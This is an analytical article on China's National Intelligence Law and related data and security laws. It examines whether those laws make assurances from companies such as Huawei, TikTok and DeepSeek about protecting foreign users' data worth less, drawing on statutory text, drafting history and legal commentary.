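# China's intelligence and security laws as grounds for discounting Chinese technology companies' assurances

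## Why would a law in China make a company's promise abroad worth less?

China's National Intelligence Law, in force since 28 June 2017, requires organisations and citizens to support the country's intelligence services. Chinese technology companies that sell network equipment, apps and artificial intelligence (AI) abroad promise not to hand foreign users' data to the Chinese government. The United States and several other governments have argued that Chinese law makes these promises worth little, and have restricted the companies' products partly for that reason.

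An assurance is a company's statement about how it will behave. A pledge is an assurance that takes the form of a public commitment about how the company will develop, test or release AI. Discounting an assurance means giving it little or no weight as evidence of what the company will do. A government can do this without calling the assurance a lie. Compelled assistance is help that a state obliges a company or person to give its security or intelligence services.

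### A promise and a duty

On 15 January 2019 Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the telecommunications company Huawei, met a group of foreign journalists in Shenzhen. According to Huawei's (2019) transcript, a reporter said that Huawei would legally have to obey if the Ministry of State Security wanted information about a foreign country, and asked what the company could tell its customers. Ren answered that he would rather shut the company down than harm them. When pressed again later, he promised, "We will certainly say no to any such request." Another reporter asked whether Huawei could fight a request in court, as Apple had fought an American one. Ren thought that the government would have to sue Huawei, and did not know whether it would.

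Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, help and cooperate with the intelligence services, and to protect any intelligence secrets they know of, according to Carlsson's *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025), a brief for Sweden's national centre on China. If the ministry asked Huawei for a foreign customer's data, Huawei could not both comply and keep Ren's promise. Ren said that no government had ever asked Huawei for improper information, so by his account this conflict had not yet arisen.

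The duty to cooperate matters to a customer outside China only if it can reach the customer's data. It could reach data that a company keeps on servers in China. It could also reach data held by a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. Carlsson finds nothing in the law to stop the parent company from instructing them to cooperate, though Huawei's lawyers have disputed that the law extends that far.

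The dispute involves a small cast:

- The party-state is the Chinese Communist Party and the government organs it directs, taken together.
- The Ministry of State Security runs China's civilian intelligence service. Military intelligence answers to a separate body, the Central Military Commission.
- Huawei makes telecommunications networks and phones. It says that its employees own it and that no government department holds any of its shares.
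- ByteDance is the Chinese parent company of TikTok, a video app that had 150 million American users by March 2023.
- DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, became widely known in January 2025 for a cheap and capable chatbot. It publishes models with open weights, meaning that others can download the trained parameters and run the models on their own computers.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the case for discounting runs as follows.

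1. The state may order a company to help. According to a summary of the law by China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, an intelligence department that is working lawfully may require any relevant organisation or citizen to give necessary support.
2. The order would be secret. Doshi (2024), who had worked on China policy at the White House, told a US Senate committee that the Party can compel Chinese companies and individuals to cooperate with intelligence services and to keep the cooperation secret.
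3. The company has no effective way to refuse. Carlsson writes that China's legal system is part of the party-state, which makes it hard for companies and individuals to resist what the authorities demand.
4. The company's promise therefore says little about what it would do under an order.

Lawyers can debate the state's power to give orders and the duty of secrecy from the text of the statutes. Evidence on whether a company can refuse comes mostly from what courts and officials do in practice and what has happened to companies that tried. If companies could refuse, a promise to do so would regain some of its value, even if the critics had read every statute correctly.

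The argument also concerns only what a company would do if an order came. It doesn't address how often orders come, or whether any has. Harrell (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data*, notes that publicly reported cases of Chinese hacking have generally not relied on the cooperation of China's international technology companies. This is real evidence in the companies' favour, though it is weaker because a company's secret help is less likely than a break-in to become public. Harrell still thinks the scale of the hacking gives American officials reason to worry that Beijing could exploit the companies as they grow.

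The argument also does not apply to every assurance a company gives. It applies to a promise to keep foreign users' messages private, because an intelligence service has an obvious use for those messages, but hardly to a phone's warranty, whose terms are of very little use to it. It is less clear whether the argument applies to a pledge to test an AI model for dangerous abilities before release.

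### Why a costless statement carries little information

Suppose one company would refuse an order from the Ministry of State Security whatever the consequences, and another would comply and keep quiet. If a journalist asks each what it would do, both will say they would refuse, because both want to keep their foreign customers. The journalist therefore can't tell from their answers which company would comply.

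A statement is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to make it if it were false. Economists call a statement that costs nothing to make and that nobody can check "cheap talk". The journalist could learn more from a promise if making it were expensive for a company that meant to comply with the state's demands, or if an outsider could catch that company breaking it. Ren's stated willingness to close Huawei has this problem because saying it at a press conference was not costly, even though closing the company would be very costly.

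TikTok's best-known assurance contains three claims of quite different value. In testimony for a congressional hearing in March 2023, its chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, stated that TikTok had never shared American users' data with the Chinese government, had never received a request to do so, and would not honour one (Fortune, 2023). Sharing data can leave traces that an inspector with enough access might find. A secret request may leave no trace outside the company, and an executive with a duty to conceal it would have to deny it. The promise to refuse could not yet be checked because, by Chew's account, TikTok had never received a request.

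Huawei still has a reason to want to keep these promises. Ren invited people to compare his words with Huawei's conduct 20 or 30 years later, and a proven breach would probably drive away many of the company's foreign customers. But Huawei would lose them only if the breach came to light, which secrecy makes less likely, and wanting to keep its promises makes no difference if it cannot refuse the government's demands.

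If honest and dishonest companies would make the same promise, hearing it should not change a listener's opinion of the company. In that case, the promise is not a bad sign, and any case against the company has to come from other evidence.

### Lying, overruled, or impossible to tell

People who discount these assurances may have any of three conclusions in mind, and they often slide from one to another.

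One charge is that the company is lying, which concerns what its executives know and intend. Proving it would take internal documents, testimony from employees, or technical signs that data went somewhere the company had said it did not. A record of earlier falsehoods would also be evidence. Radio Free Asia's *TikTok CEO denies links to Chinese Communist Party* reports that at the 2023 hearing, lawmakers from both parties said TikTok had already been caught lying about its collection of keystroke data and spying on journalists. Such evidence damages a company's word regardless of Chinese law, and an American company with the same record would deserve the same distrust.

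Another reason is that the state could overrule a company that means what it says. Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas, made this argument as the hearing closed. Good Morning America (2023) reports that he allowed that TikTok might not have shared any data yet, but said it could be forced to comply with a future request. This argument applies even if Chew was honest. Assessing it requires evidence about the state's legal powers, the penalties for refusal, the independence of the courts, and any cases in which a company refused without being punished.

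The most modest of the three conclusions is that outsiders cannot tell whether a Chinese company is working for the Party. *We Can't Tell if Chinese Firms Work for the Party* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned Western governments against automatically concluding that Chinese companies act as the Party's agents, because the companies still make their own business decisions. It also found that laws, unspoken rules and Party committees (Communist Party organisations inside companies) had made it hard to distinguish private companies from state-owned ones. To support this conclusion, a critic needs evidence of what outsiders can see, such as what an auditor may inspect and what a company may legally disclose. Good behaviour alone does not rebut it, because a company that was hiding its cooperation well would look much the same to outsiders.

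According to the same CNAS article, the US Justice Department announced two indictments of Huawei on 28 January 2019, alleging that it had tried to steal information from T-Mobile and had committed fraud to evade American sanctions on Iran. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, made clear that the charges alleged no illegal conduct by the Communist Party, but added that China's Cybersecurity Law requires Huawei and other Chinese companies to give the government access to their data. The indictments concerned Huawei's honesty and Wray's remark concerned the state's power, and neither was evidence for the other. The article took his remark as typical of the belief, by then widespread among American policymakers, that the Party controls all Chinese companies, though that belief goes well beyond both the charges and the remark.

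### Timeline, 2012 to 2026

- October 2012: The intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives urges American companies not to buy network equipment from Huawei or its Chinese rival ZTE.
- 2014 to 2016: China passes a Counter-Espionage Law, a National Security Law and a Cybersecurity Law, one a year.
- June 2017: The Cybersecurity Law and the National Intelligence Law take effect.
- May 2018: Huawei submits an opinion by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun to the US telecommunications regulator, to counter fears about the new laws.
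- January 2019: Ren promises to refuse requests for customers' data. Two weeks later the United States announces its indictments of Huawei.
- March 2023: Chew testifies before Congress.
- July 2023: A revised Counter-Espionage Law takes effect. As NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, describes the change, espionage now covers any documents, data or materials related to national security interests, and no longer only state secrets and intelligence.
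- 2024: The United States adopts a law that bans distribution of TikTok unless ByteDance sells it, a step known as divestiture.
- January 2025: President Donald Trump moves to delay enforcement of that law on his first day back in office, to allow time for a deal.
- February 2025: South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries block DeepSeek on their computers, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) recounts.
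- October 2025: China amends the Cybersecurity Law.
- October 2026: The US Department of Homeland Security publishes an order that removes DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies. The order dates from late July, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*.

The committee warned about Huawei more than four years before the National Intelligence Law, so American suspicion did not begin with the law. But the law gave officials a published duty they could cite to support that suspicion.

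### Four positions

Some hold that the laws defeat the assurances. Within a month of the National Intelligence Law's passage, Tanner (2017) warned in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that it created ill-defined and open-ended obligations. The American order against DeepSeek rests partly on the same concern. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, the order cites the company's obligation to give the Chinese government certain access. It also cites known technical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's products.

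Beijing and Huawei reply that foreigners misread the laws. The Financial Times reported in March 2019 that Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, accepted that organisations and citizens must assist intelligence work but said that China asks its companies to obey local law abroad. Zhong Lun's 37-page opinion made the legal case for Huawei, that the state has no power to order the kind of help foreign governments fear. Beijing also objects to the use of these laws as an argument against Chinese companies. After the DeepSeek order, The Straits Times' *China opposes ban on use of DeepSeek by US government agencies* quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, accusing Washington of overstretching the concept of national security.

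A third group thinks the law's wording is irrelevant because the state can compel help anyway. Carlsson comes close to this view. She attributes the difficulty of refusing the state to basic power relations and custom rather than statute, and concludes that the National Intelligence Law made no practical difference to Chinese citizens. If she is right, proving that Article 7 is narrow does not make a company's promise more reliable.

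TikTok has argued that outside checks can replace trust. Chew told Congress that protected American data would be governed by American law and controlled by a US-led security team, which in his view removed the worry that Chinese law could reach it. Such checking is called verification, in which outsiders establish, without relying on the company's word, whether it is keeping an assurance. To work against compelled assistance, verification must detect or physically prevent cooperation that people inside the company would have a duty to hide.

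## What does Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law require?

The first of Article 7's two sentences imposes a duty to cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep its secrets. The second provides for state protection of those who help. Neither sentence mentions companies, data, foreign countries or penalties, so lawyers who disagree about Article 7 base their arguments mostly on the surrounding articles.

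The official text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017), has 32 articles, and English versions differ on important points. The verb in Article 14, *yaoqiu*, can mean to ask or to demand. Tanner writes that intelligence agencies "may demand" help, while China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China (2018)* has "may require". The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by its intelligence service, uses the milder "request". Some English versions of Article 10 omit "in accordance with law", a phrase in the Chinese text that matters a good deal to the law's defenders.

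### What the agencies may ask for

Article 5 assigns intelligence work to the state security organs, the intelligence branches of the police, and military intelligence. Article 7 creates a standing duty to help these agencies, and Article 14 allows an officer working lawfully to invoke that duty to request "necessary" support.

Article 14 does not require officers to obtain approval, show their credentials or issue a written order before demanding a company's help. By contrast, Article 15 requires an agency to go through strict approval procedures before using technical surveillance, and Article 16 requires officers to obtain approval and show their credentials before entering restricted premises, questioning people, or inspecting and taking away files. Other rules may impose such requirements. Under the statute alone, though, an officer could make the demand in conversation, and the company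 might then hold no document for an auditor to find. Tanner reports that a corporate cybersecurity specialist feared something like this shortly before the law passed: officers would turn up at a firm's Beijing office, show their badges and demand technical help.

Under Article 17, officers may take priority use of vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, or requisition them, and where necessary may set up workspaces and install equipment. Afterwards they must return or restore what they took, pay the fees due and compensate the owner for any damage. The law has no definition that settles whether "communications equipment" covers only items such as an employee's phone or also parts of a telecommunications company's network.

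Article 10 authorises the intelligence agencies to work inside and outside China, using the necessary means, methods and channels in accordance with law. Article 11 requires them to collect intelligence about acts that endanger China's national security and interests, to help prevent, stop or punish those acts. It covers acts that foreign people or organisations commit themselves, direct or pay others to commit, or commit in collusion with people inside China. Much of the disagreement over Article 7 is about whether Article 11 describes one of the agencies' tasks or limits their work to that task.

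### Limits, complaints and penalties

Several articles restrain the agencies. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and uphold the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed or abuse their powers, or to disclose state secrets, trade secrets or personal information. Under Article 31, officers who do so face disciplinary sanctions or, if they have committed a crime, prosecution. Article 27 allows anyone to report an abuse, requires the body that accepts the complaint to investigate promptly and tell the complainant the result, and forbids retaliation.

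All of these protections are aimed at officers who break the rules, so they do little for a company that objects to a lawful demand because it would betray its foreign customers. Article 19 bars officers from passing a customer's data to outsiders, but it does not stop the agency from obtaining the data. Article 27 does not suspend a demand while a complaint is being investigated. Tanner adds that the law has no procedure for a lawsuit, and that companies may have to complain to the same agencies they are complaining about.

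The statute also gives judges no role in approving the agencies' actions. Amnesty International's *China Submission to the NPC Standing Committee’s Legislative Affairs Commission* (2017) objected that the draft did not require an independent and impartial court to approve the agencies' measures case by case. Articles 15 and 16 of the final law still require approval without naming the body that gives it.

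Article 28 sets the penalties for obstructing intelligence work. The intelligence agency can recommend that the offender's employer discipline them, or the state security organs or police can issue a warning or detain them for up to 15 days. If the obstruction amounts to a crime, the offender is prosecuted. Article 29 sets the same penalties for leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work. No article sets a penalty for failing to support, assist or cooperate.

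Article 7 requires both cooperation and secrecy, but on the wording of Chinese law alone, an executive faces a clearer threat for revealing a request than for refusing it. A person who reveals a secret demand risks detention under Article 29 if the demand counts as a state secret, while a person who merely declines it risks detention only if declining counts as obstruction. This is another reason why a statement such as Shou Zi Chew's, that TikTok had never received a request, is hard to take as evidence.

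The law also offers inducements to cooperate. Article 9 provides for honours and rewards for major contributions to intelligence work, and Article 25 provides for compensation to individuals and organisations that lose property by helping. It is unclear whether a company could claim for foreign contracts it lost after its cooperation became known. If it could, the commercial motive for refusing would be slightly weaker than it appears.

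### The word that disappeared

The legislature published a draft on 16 May 2017 and invited comments until 4 June, according to *A New Chinese National Intelligence Law Is on Its Way* (2017), a note by the law firm Jones Day. The drafters then rewrote the central duty before the legislature passed the final version on 27 June.

In the draft, that duty was in Article 6 and applied to state organs, armed forces, political parties, social organisations, enterprises, public institutions and citizens. The final Article 7 lists only "organisations" and "citizens", omitting "enterprises", the word that most plainly described Huawei.

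Tanner reads the change as a retreat by drafters who had tried to place more explicit demands on corporations and had to accept a softer text. He doubts this gave companies much relief, because an intelligence officer can still approach a company's staff as individuals or citizens. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling's *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019) concludes instead that the legislature chose a broad catch-all term in place of a list that might have had gaps. Carlsson agrees and calls the choice deliberate, but she links to the law firm's report, so her view is not fully independent.

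The catch-all reading of whom the law covers is the better one. The revision deleted armed forces, political parties and public institutions along with enterprises, so if deletion meant exemption, the army would also be exempt from helping with intelligence, which is an unlikely aim for an intelligence law. "Organisation" in its ordinary sense includes a company, and the law's defenders do not seem to contest this. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, sets out four claims from the legal opinion that Huawei commissioned, and none of them is that a company is not an organisation.

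Tanner could still be right about the politics. Companies may have lobbied against being named, and the drafters may have responded by using a vaguer word with the same legal effect. Neither Tanner nor the Swedish firm cites any explanation from the drafters for the deletion, so both are inferring a motive by comparing two versions of the sentence.

### The case that the duty is broad

Tanner mainly argues that the law moved citizens' obligations from defence to offence. The Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 required people and organisations to prevent and stop espionage against China, while the National Intelligence Law requires them to help China's agencies gather intelligence. He grants that the powers to enter premises, question people and requisition equipment, which had alarmed the press, were mostly in earlier laws already. But he thinks the affirmative duty to take part in intelligence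 work is new.

His second argument is that the law does not define "intelligence" or "intelligence work". Article 2 ties the work to Xi Jinping's "overall national security concept", which extends to political, economic, social, technological and cultural matters. Under the same article, intelligence work provides information for major state decisions and protects, among other things, the state's political power, the people's welfare and sustainable economic development. Tanner contrasts this with Executive Order 12333, a basic authority for American intelligence collection, which defines the activities it covers in detail and lists limits and prohibitions. Amnesty made much the same complaint about the draft, concluding that the wording would let agencies collect information on individuals and organisations in essentially all circumstances, whenever they thought it necessary.

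Tanner also points out that the law gives people no right to refuse. China's Criminal Procedure Law requires anyone the police question to answer truthfully and gives them no right to silence. He is unsure whether the intelligence law imposes the same duty on people questioned by intelligence officers. He adds that the law does not define "obstruct", so an official could treat a simple refusal as obstruction and apply Article 28.

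The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, a commentary on an Australian policy institute's website, supports that last step. Under rules issued in 2017 for the Counter-Espionage Law, refusing to assist when legally obliged to do so shows an intention to obstruct. If officials applied the same reading to the intelligence law, Article 28 would punish refusal after all.

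That analogy comes from a different statute, however, and can also support the opposite conclusion. According to the same commentary, the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law states that organisations and individuals "must not refuse" to provide information during an investigation. China's legislators therefore knew how to forbid refusal explicitly, but left that wording out of the intelligence law three years later. A court that paid close attention to drafting would have to give the difference some weight, though an officer demanding cooperation in person might not.

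The Government of Canada's analysis finds that the law officially authorizes practices that the Chinese services had long been observed using, including compelling citizens to cooperate and commandeering transport. The shift to offence that Tanner describes may therefore have changed the published law more than what officers did.

### The case that the duty is narrow

Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University defended the law in the *Financial Times*. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) quotes him as accepting that Article 7 obliges citizens to support intelligence work, but insisting that it "does not authorize pre-emptive spying" and that the work must be defensive. The article replies that he conceded the main point, since citizens must still spy and the only question is when they start. This reply overlooks the defensive limit Gu described.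 If intelligence work is purely defensive, a company has no duty to help steal a foreign rival's designs or a foreign ministry's negotiating position, which would matter to a foreign customer.

The statute does not confine intelligence work to defence, which counts against Gu's argument. Under Article 2, intelligence work includes informing major state decisions, which any foreign intelligence service does by finding out what other governments intend. Article 10 authorises intelligence work abroad by all necessary means. It requires this work to be done "in accordance with law", but that refers to Chinese law.

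Jeremy Daum, a lawyer who runs the translation site China Law Translate, made a more careful case for a narrow reading in 2024. He thought it far from clear that Article 7 was meant to make people actively gather or share information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and the law's penalties apply only to those who obstruct intelligence work. The duty is also to help "in accordance with law", which might include China's statute protecting personal information. The law doesn't define "intelligence", so Daum took Article 11 as the best clue to its meaning. On that reading, intelligence is information about foreign-linked conduct that endangers China, which the agencies gather to prevent, stop or punish that conduct.

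Article 12 supports him. It lets the agencies form cooperative relationships with individuals and organisations and commission work from them. If Article 14 already allowed an officer to order any company to carry out intelligence tasks, this separate power would seem unnecessary. The two articles fit together better if Article 14 covers support, such as access, facilities and answers to questions, and Article 12 covers the tasks themselves. This reading gives a company little protection against demands for data, since handing over a file is easily described as support.

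The history of Article 11 supports the same reading. Article 4 of China's older State Security Law, in the English text on the UN refugee agency's Refworld database, defines an "act endangering State security" with the same three-part formula: foreigners acting themselves, others acting at their instigation or with their money, and people in China acting in collusion with them. That law used the formula to identify threats to China. By reusing it, the drafters of Article 11 gave the agencies a list of targets taken from counter-espionage.

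The phrase "in accordance with law" in Article 7 supports Daum's argument less than it first appears to. It qualifies how citizens and organisations must help. It could mean that they need to help only as far as other laws permit, which is the reading Daum needs. It could also mean that they must help as the laws require, which would limit nothing. Even on the first reading, someone has to decide whether a given demand is lawful, and the statute gives the company no forum to raise that question before it complies.

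The narrow reading, if correct, would protect some foreign customers but not others. Suppose an exile group in Berlin takes money from a European foundation and campaigns about Chinese policy in Xinjiang, and its members use a Chinese-owned app. If Chinese officials regard the campaign as a danger to national security, information about the group's contacts clearly falls within Article 11. The Government of Canada's analysis describes terrorists, spies and dissidents as the targets on a narrow reading. On a wider reading, it adds people who "fabricate or distort" facts about China, an offence in the counter-espionage rules that officials have stretched to cover discussion of China's human rights record. A European trade negotiator's emails, by contrast, are hard to fit under Article 11 on the narrow reading, though Article 2 easily covers them on the broad one.

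Daum wrote that nothing in the law's wording hinders Chinese espionage, and that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services in any meaningful way. His title states that what the law says does not matter. He did not offer his analysis as a reason to trust Chinese companies.

### Reach beyond China's borders

Extraterritorial reach is the application of a country's law to people, companies or data outside its borders. Article 10 allows Chinese agencies to operate abroad, but that doesn't mean Article 7 binds everyone abroad who could help them. People often conflate these two claims. The Strategist's commentary, for instance, describes the duty of Chinese citizens and companies as applying regardless of geographic boundaries.

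Mannheimer Swartling's report is the most detailed attempt to work out who has a duty under Article 7. The firm acknowledges that it read an English version of the law literally and in the light of public international law, rather than as part of China's domestic legal system. It also left aside what the law requires people to do. The report can therefore show that neither the wording nor international law rules out a wide reach, but not how a Chinese ministry or court applies the law.

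The firm's main textual argument is that China's Cybersecurity Law expressly applies within the territory of the People's Republic, while the National Intelligence Law has no such clause. The firm infers that the legislature may have wanted to keep the option of applying the intelligence law abroad. But drafters who assumed that a Chinese statute applies only in China would probably also have left the clause out.

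Article 7 clearly covers a Chinese parent company, because any company established in China is an organisation under the article, whether it is privately or state owned. The company's directors and employees who are Chinese citizens also have the duty personally. The authorities can demand any data the company holds in China.

The firm finds three independent ways the law could affect the parent's foreign subsidiary. China might claim jurisdiction over the subsidiary itself, on the principle that a corporate group takes its nationality from its headquarters. Any Chinese citizens among the subsidiary's managers and staff have their own duty under the law. And the parent, which is under the duty in China, can use its ordinary rights as owner to instruct the subsidiary or replace its managers with Chinese citizens.

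The claim of direct jurisdiction is the weakest of these. The firm accepts that international law lets a state regulate foreign subsidiaries only in restricted cases. It supports the claim with a counter-espionage rule under which a foreign organisation includes its branches in China. That rule concerns foreign groups inside China, so it shows at most that Chinese drafters will treat a branch and its head office as one body. Yang reports that Huawei's commissioned opinion holds that subsidiaries and employees outside China are not subject to the law's territorial jurisdiction.

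Even if the opinion is right about that, the parent still controls the subsidiary. A ministry that wants data from a subsidiary in Germany can put its demand to the headquarters in Shenzhen, without claiming authority over the German company. German law might stop the transfer, as might a technical arrangement that keeps the headquarters from reaching the data. Both Mannheimer Swartling and Carlsson recognise that cooperation abroad could break local law. Beijing says it asks its companies to obey local law abroad, but the statute contains no such instruction and no rule for what a company should do when Chinese and local law conflict.

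A Chinese employee overseas is more exposed to Article 7 than the foreign company that employs them. The article applies to citizens, and China's constitution bases citizenship on nationality, wherever a person lives. The Swedish firm concludes that the law could therefore cover Chinese citizens abroad, including those who work for companies with no Chinese owner. Carlsson says it does. She adds that China does not recognise dual nationality, so it still treats a person who acquires a second passport without giving up the Chinese one as a Chinese citizen. Chinese authorities have also claimed that the publisher Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen, had taken back his Chinese citizenship.

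Some accounts overstate whom the law covers. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, describes cooperation as a requirement for "all Chinese everywhere". The law binds Chinese citizens, so a Canadian citizen of Chinese descent without Chinese nationality has no duty under it. Carlsson warns that legal status may offer limited protection in practice, because the authorities can pressure people through relatives or property in China. But this pressure does not come from Article 7, and anyone with such ties could face it.

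The law also covers a foreign company's branch in China. Tanner noted in 2017 that the duty is not confined to Chinese organisations, and Mannheimer Swartling and Carlsson both conclude that it covers foreign-owned businesses established in China. NCSC warned American firms that Chinese laws may compel the Chinese nationals they employ in China to assist intelligence efforts. The foreign parent is not covered, because it is not a Chinese organisation and its Chinese subsidiary cannot give it orders.

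Treating a Chinese group differently from a foreign one is justified because the company subject to the duty controls the rest of the group, whereas an American group's Chinese subsidiary takes instructions from a parent that isn't subject to it. The difference shrinks for data and staff inside China. An American company's promise about files on a server in Shanghai faces nearly the same legal objection as a Chinese company's would.

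### What the wording settles

The law has changed very little since 2017. The legislature amended it on 27 April 2018, in a decision that revised six laws. A comparison with the original text in the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) shows one visible difference. The amendment added the departments for veterans' affairs and medical insurance to Article 24's list of departments that help to resettle people who have served the intelligence agencies. It did not change the duty to cooperate. JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家情報法（仮訳）* (2026), a Japanese translation that Japan's trade promotion agency updated in March 2026, still gives the April 2018 version.

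Tanner expected the next important decisions to come in implementing rules, which often define what vague Chinese statutes mean in practice. He also warned that officials might keep such rules secret or circulate them only internally. Eight years later, Carlsson still used the published rules of the Counter-Espionage Law to explain what might count as a danger to national security. A lack of published rules therefore does not prove that officers have none.

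The law clearly gives companies a duty to help, lets the agencies call on it, and requires helpers to keep the work secret. A Chinese company that denied having any such duty would be wrong. The wording leaves open whether a refusal counts as obstruction, whether Article 11 limits what an agency may ask for, and whether a subsidiary abroad has the duty itself. A judgment or an official interpretation could answer these questions, but lawyers whom Yang consulted in 2019 noted that nobody had ever tested the law on a company's obligation to gather intelligence against its customers.

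## What do China's other security and data laws add?

Several Chinese laws besides Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law oblige companies to help security agencies, and some specify the kind of help and the penalty for refusing. Other rules weaken a company's assurances even if no officer demands help, because they give officials early knowledge of software flaws or limit what the company may tell outsiders.

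### Laws that compel help

The duty to help appears in four other laws:

- The National Security Law of 2015 requires "necessary support and assistance" to state security, police and relevant military organs, as China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* (2020) summarises it. The same list of duties includes keeping state secrets.
- The Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, and an amended version has been in force since 1 January 2026. Article 30 requires network operators to "provide technical support and assistance" to police and national security agencies that are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes, in the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026).
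- The Data Security Law of 2021 deals with demands for data. When police or national security organs need data for national security or a criminal investigation, Article 35 provides that "the relevant organizations and individuals shall cooperate", according to the English text in China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021).
- The Counter-Espionage Law dates from 2014, and the legislature revised it in 2023. Under Article 41, telecommunications and internet companies "shall provide necessary support and assistance" when a state security organ investigates espionage. Article 59 punishes anyone who refuses such an organ access to data, as China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023) translates it.

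The National Security Law is as vague as Article 7. The other three are more specific, and Article 35 of the Data Security Law probably matters most in practice. It expressly covers data, so an officer who wants a customer's file does not need to show that handing it over counts as intelligence work. Article 48 makes refusal itself an offence, so for data it hardly matters that lawyers can dispute whether a refusal counts as obstruction under the National Intelligence Law. A company that refuses must pay between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $74,000), and the managers responsible may have to pay up to 100,000 yuan each.

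A company the size of Huawei or ByteDance could easily pay that fine to keep its foreign customers. The Counter-Espionage Law has heavier penalties. Article 60 allows up to ten days' detention for intentionally obstructing a state security organ, or for withholding evidence about someone the person knows to be a spy. Article 54 lets the organ recommend that regulators suspend a company's business or revoke its licences for "a violation of this Law". That phrase could cover a refusal to hand over data, but it comes at the end of an article about committing espionage, so a court could limit it to espionage.

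These laws give companies some procedural protection that the National Intelligence Law lacks. Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires the agency to complete "strict approval formalities" before it obtains data, but doesn't specify who must approve. The Counter-Espionage Law entitles a company to notice of a penalty and a chance to defend itself. The company can then apply for an official review within 60 days and, if that fails, sue within 15 days of the result. In 2019, Ren Zhengfei told reporters he thought the government would have to sue Huawei if it refused. Under the 2023 Counter-Espionage Law, the state security organ can impose the fine itself, so Huawei would have to sue, and it would have no fine to contest until it had refused.

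The purposes in these laws are narrower than those in the National Intelligence Law, which include informing major state decisions. An agency that wanted a European trade negotiator's emails under Article 35 would have to say it needed them for national security or a criminal case. This limit is weak because, as Kokas points out in *China's 2021 Data Security Law*, the Data Security Law does not define a national security interest. Military intelligence, which Article 35 does not mention, would have to rely on the vaguer duties in the National Security Law or the National Intelligence Law.

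Foreign accounts sometimes overstate these duties. According to ODNI's *Safeguarding Our Future*, a 2023 summary for American companies, the Cybersecurity Law requires data stored in China to be accessible to the intelligence services. Kokas writes that it requires companies to move important national data to government-run servers. The text supports neither description. Article 30 requires companies to assist with lawful activities, and Article 39 requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy and telecommunications networks, to keep personal and important data in China. Operators can keep it on their own servers. Christopher Wray went too far for the same reason in 2019, when he said the law requires Chinese companies to give the government access to their data. A company's promise to refuse requests would be meaningless if agencies had a standing connection to its servers.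 Because agencies have to ask, the company at least has a chance to refuse.

### The two-day rule on software flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to break in. Since 1 September 2021, companies that provide network products in China have had to report any vulnerability they discover in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules, which the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) reproduces in English, require the report to state the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics, likely harm and reach. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, still lists the two-day deadline.

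The deadline matters abroad because companies generally sell the same code at home and overseas. Suppose a Chinese manufacturer finds a flaw in a router that it sells to a German hospital. It must send the ministry the details within two days. It must also fix the flaw promptly and warn affected users, but the rules set no fixed deadline for either, and writing a fix usually takes longer than filing a report. Until the hospital installs the fix, anyone with access to the report knows of a possible way into its network. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) report in *Sleight of hand* that the American security company Mandiant found that manufacturers took an average of nine days to fix a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019. They add that nobody outside China knows the figure for Chinese companies.

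The manufacturer could keep every promise it had made about customers' data and still supply information that an intelligence service could use to take the messages itself. Because the manufacturer would have received no request and handed over no messages, an assurance about refusing requests does not cover this risk.

The evidence that China's hackers have access to the reports is fairly strong. Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry passes reports to the police and to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC shares vulnerability data with partner organisations, including the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau and a Chinese military contractor that investigators had linked to the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) went further, finding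 that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government.

It is harder to show how much the 2021 rules added. Microsoft said they were "likely" behind a rise in Chinese groups' use of previously unknown flaws, but it had less than a year of data. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the Ministry of State Security was delaying publication of serious flaws so that its hackers could use them first. That finding concerned an older database that the ministry runs, to which companies then contributed voluntarily. By 2023, 151 security companies had signed up to support it. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership conditions that these companies must supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, 141 of them critical. The ministry therefore had a large supply of flaws apart from the 2021 rules. The rules gave officials the flaws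 that companies find in their own products, which they could previously obtain only if a company volunteered them.

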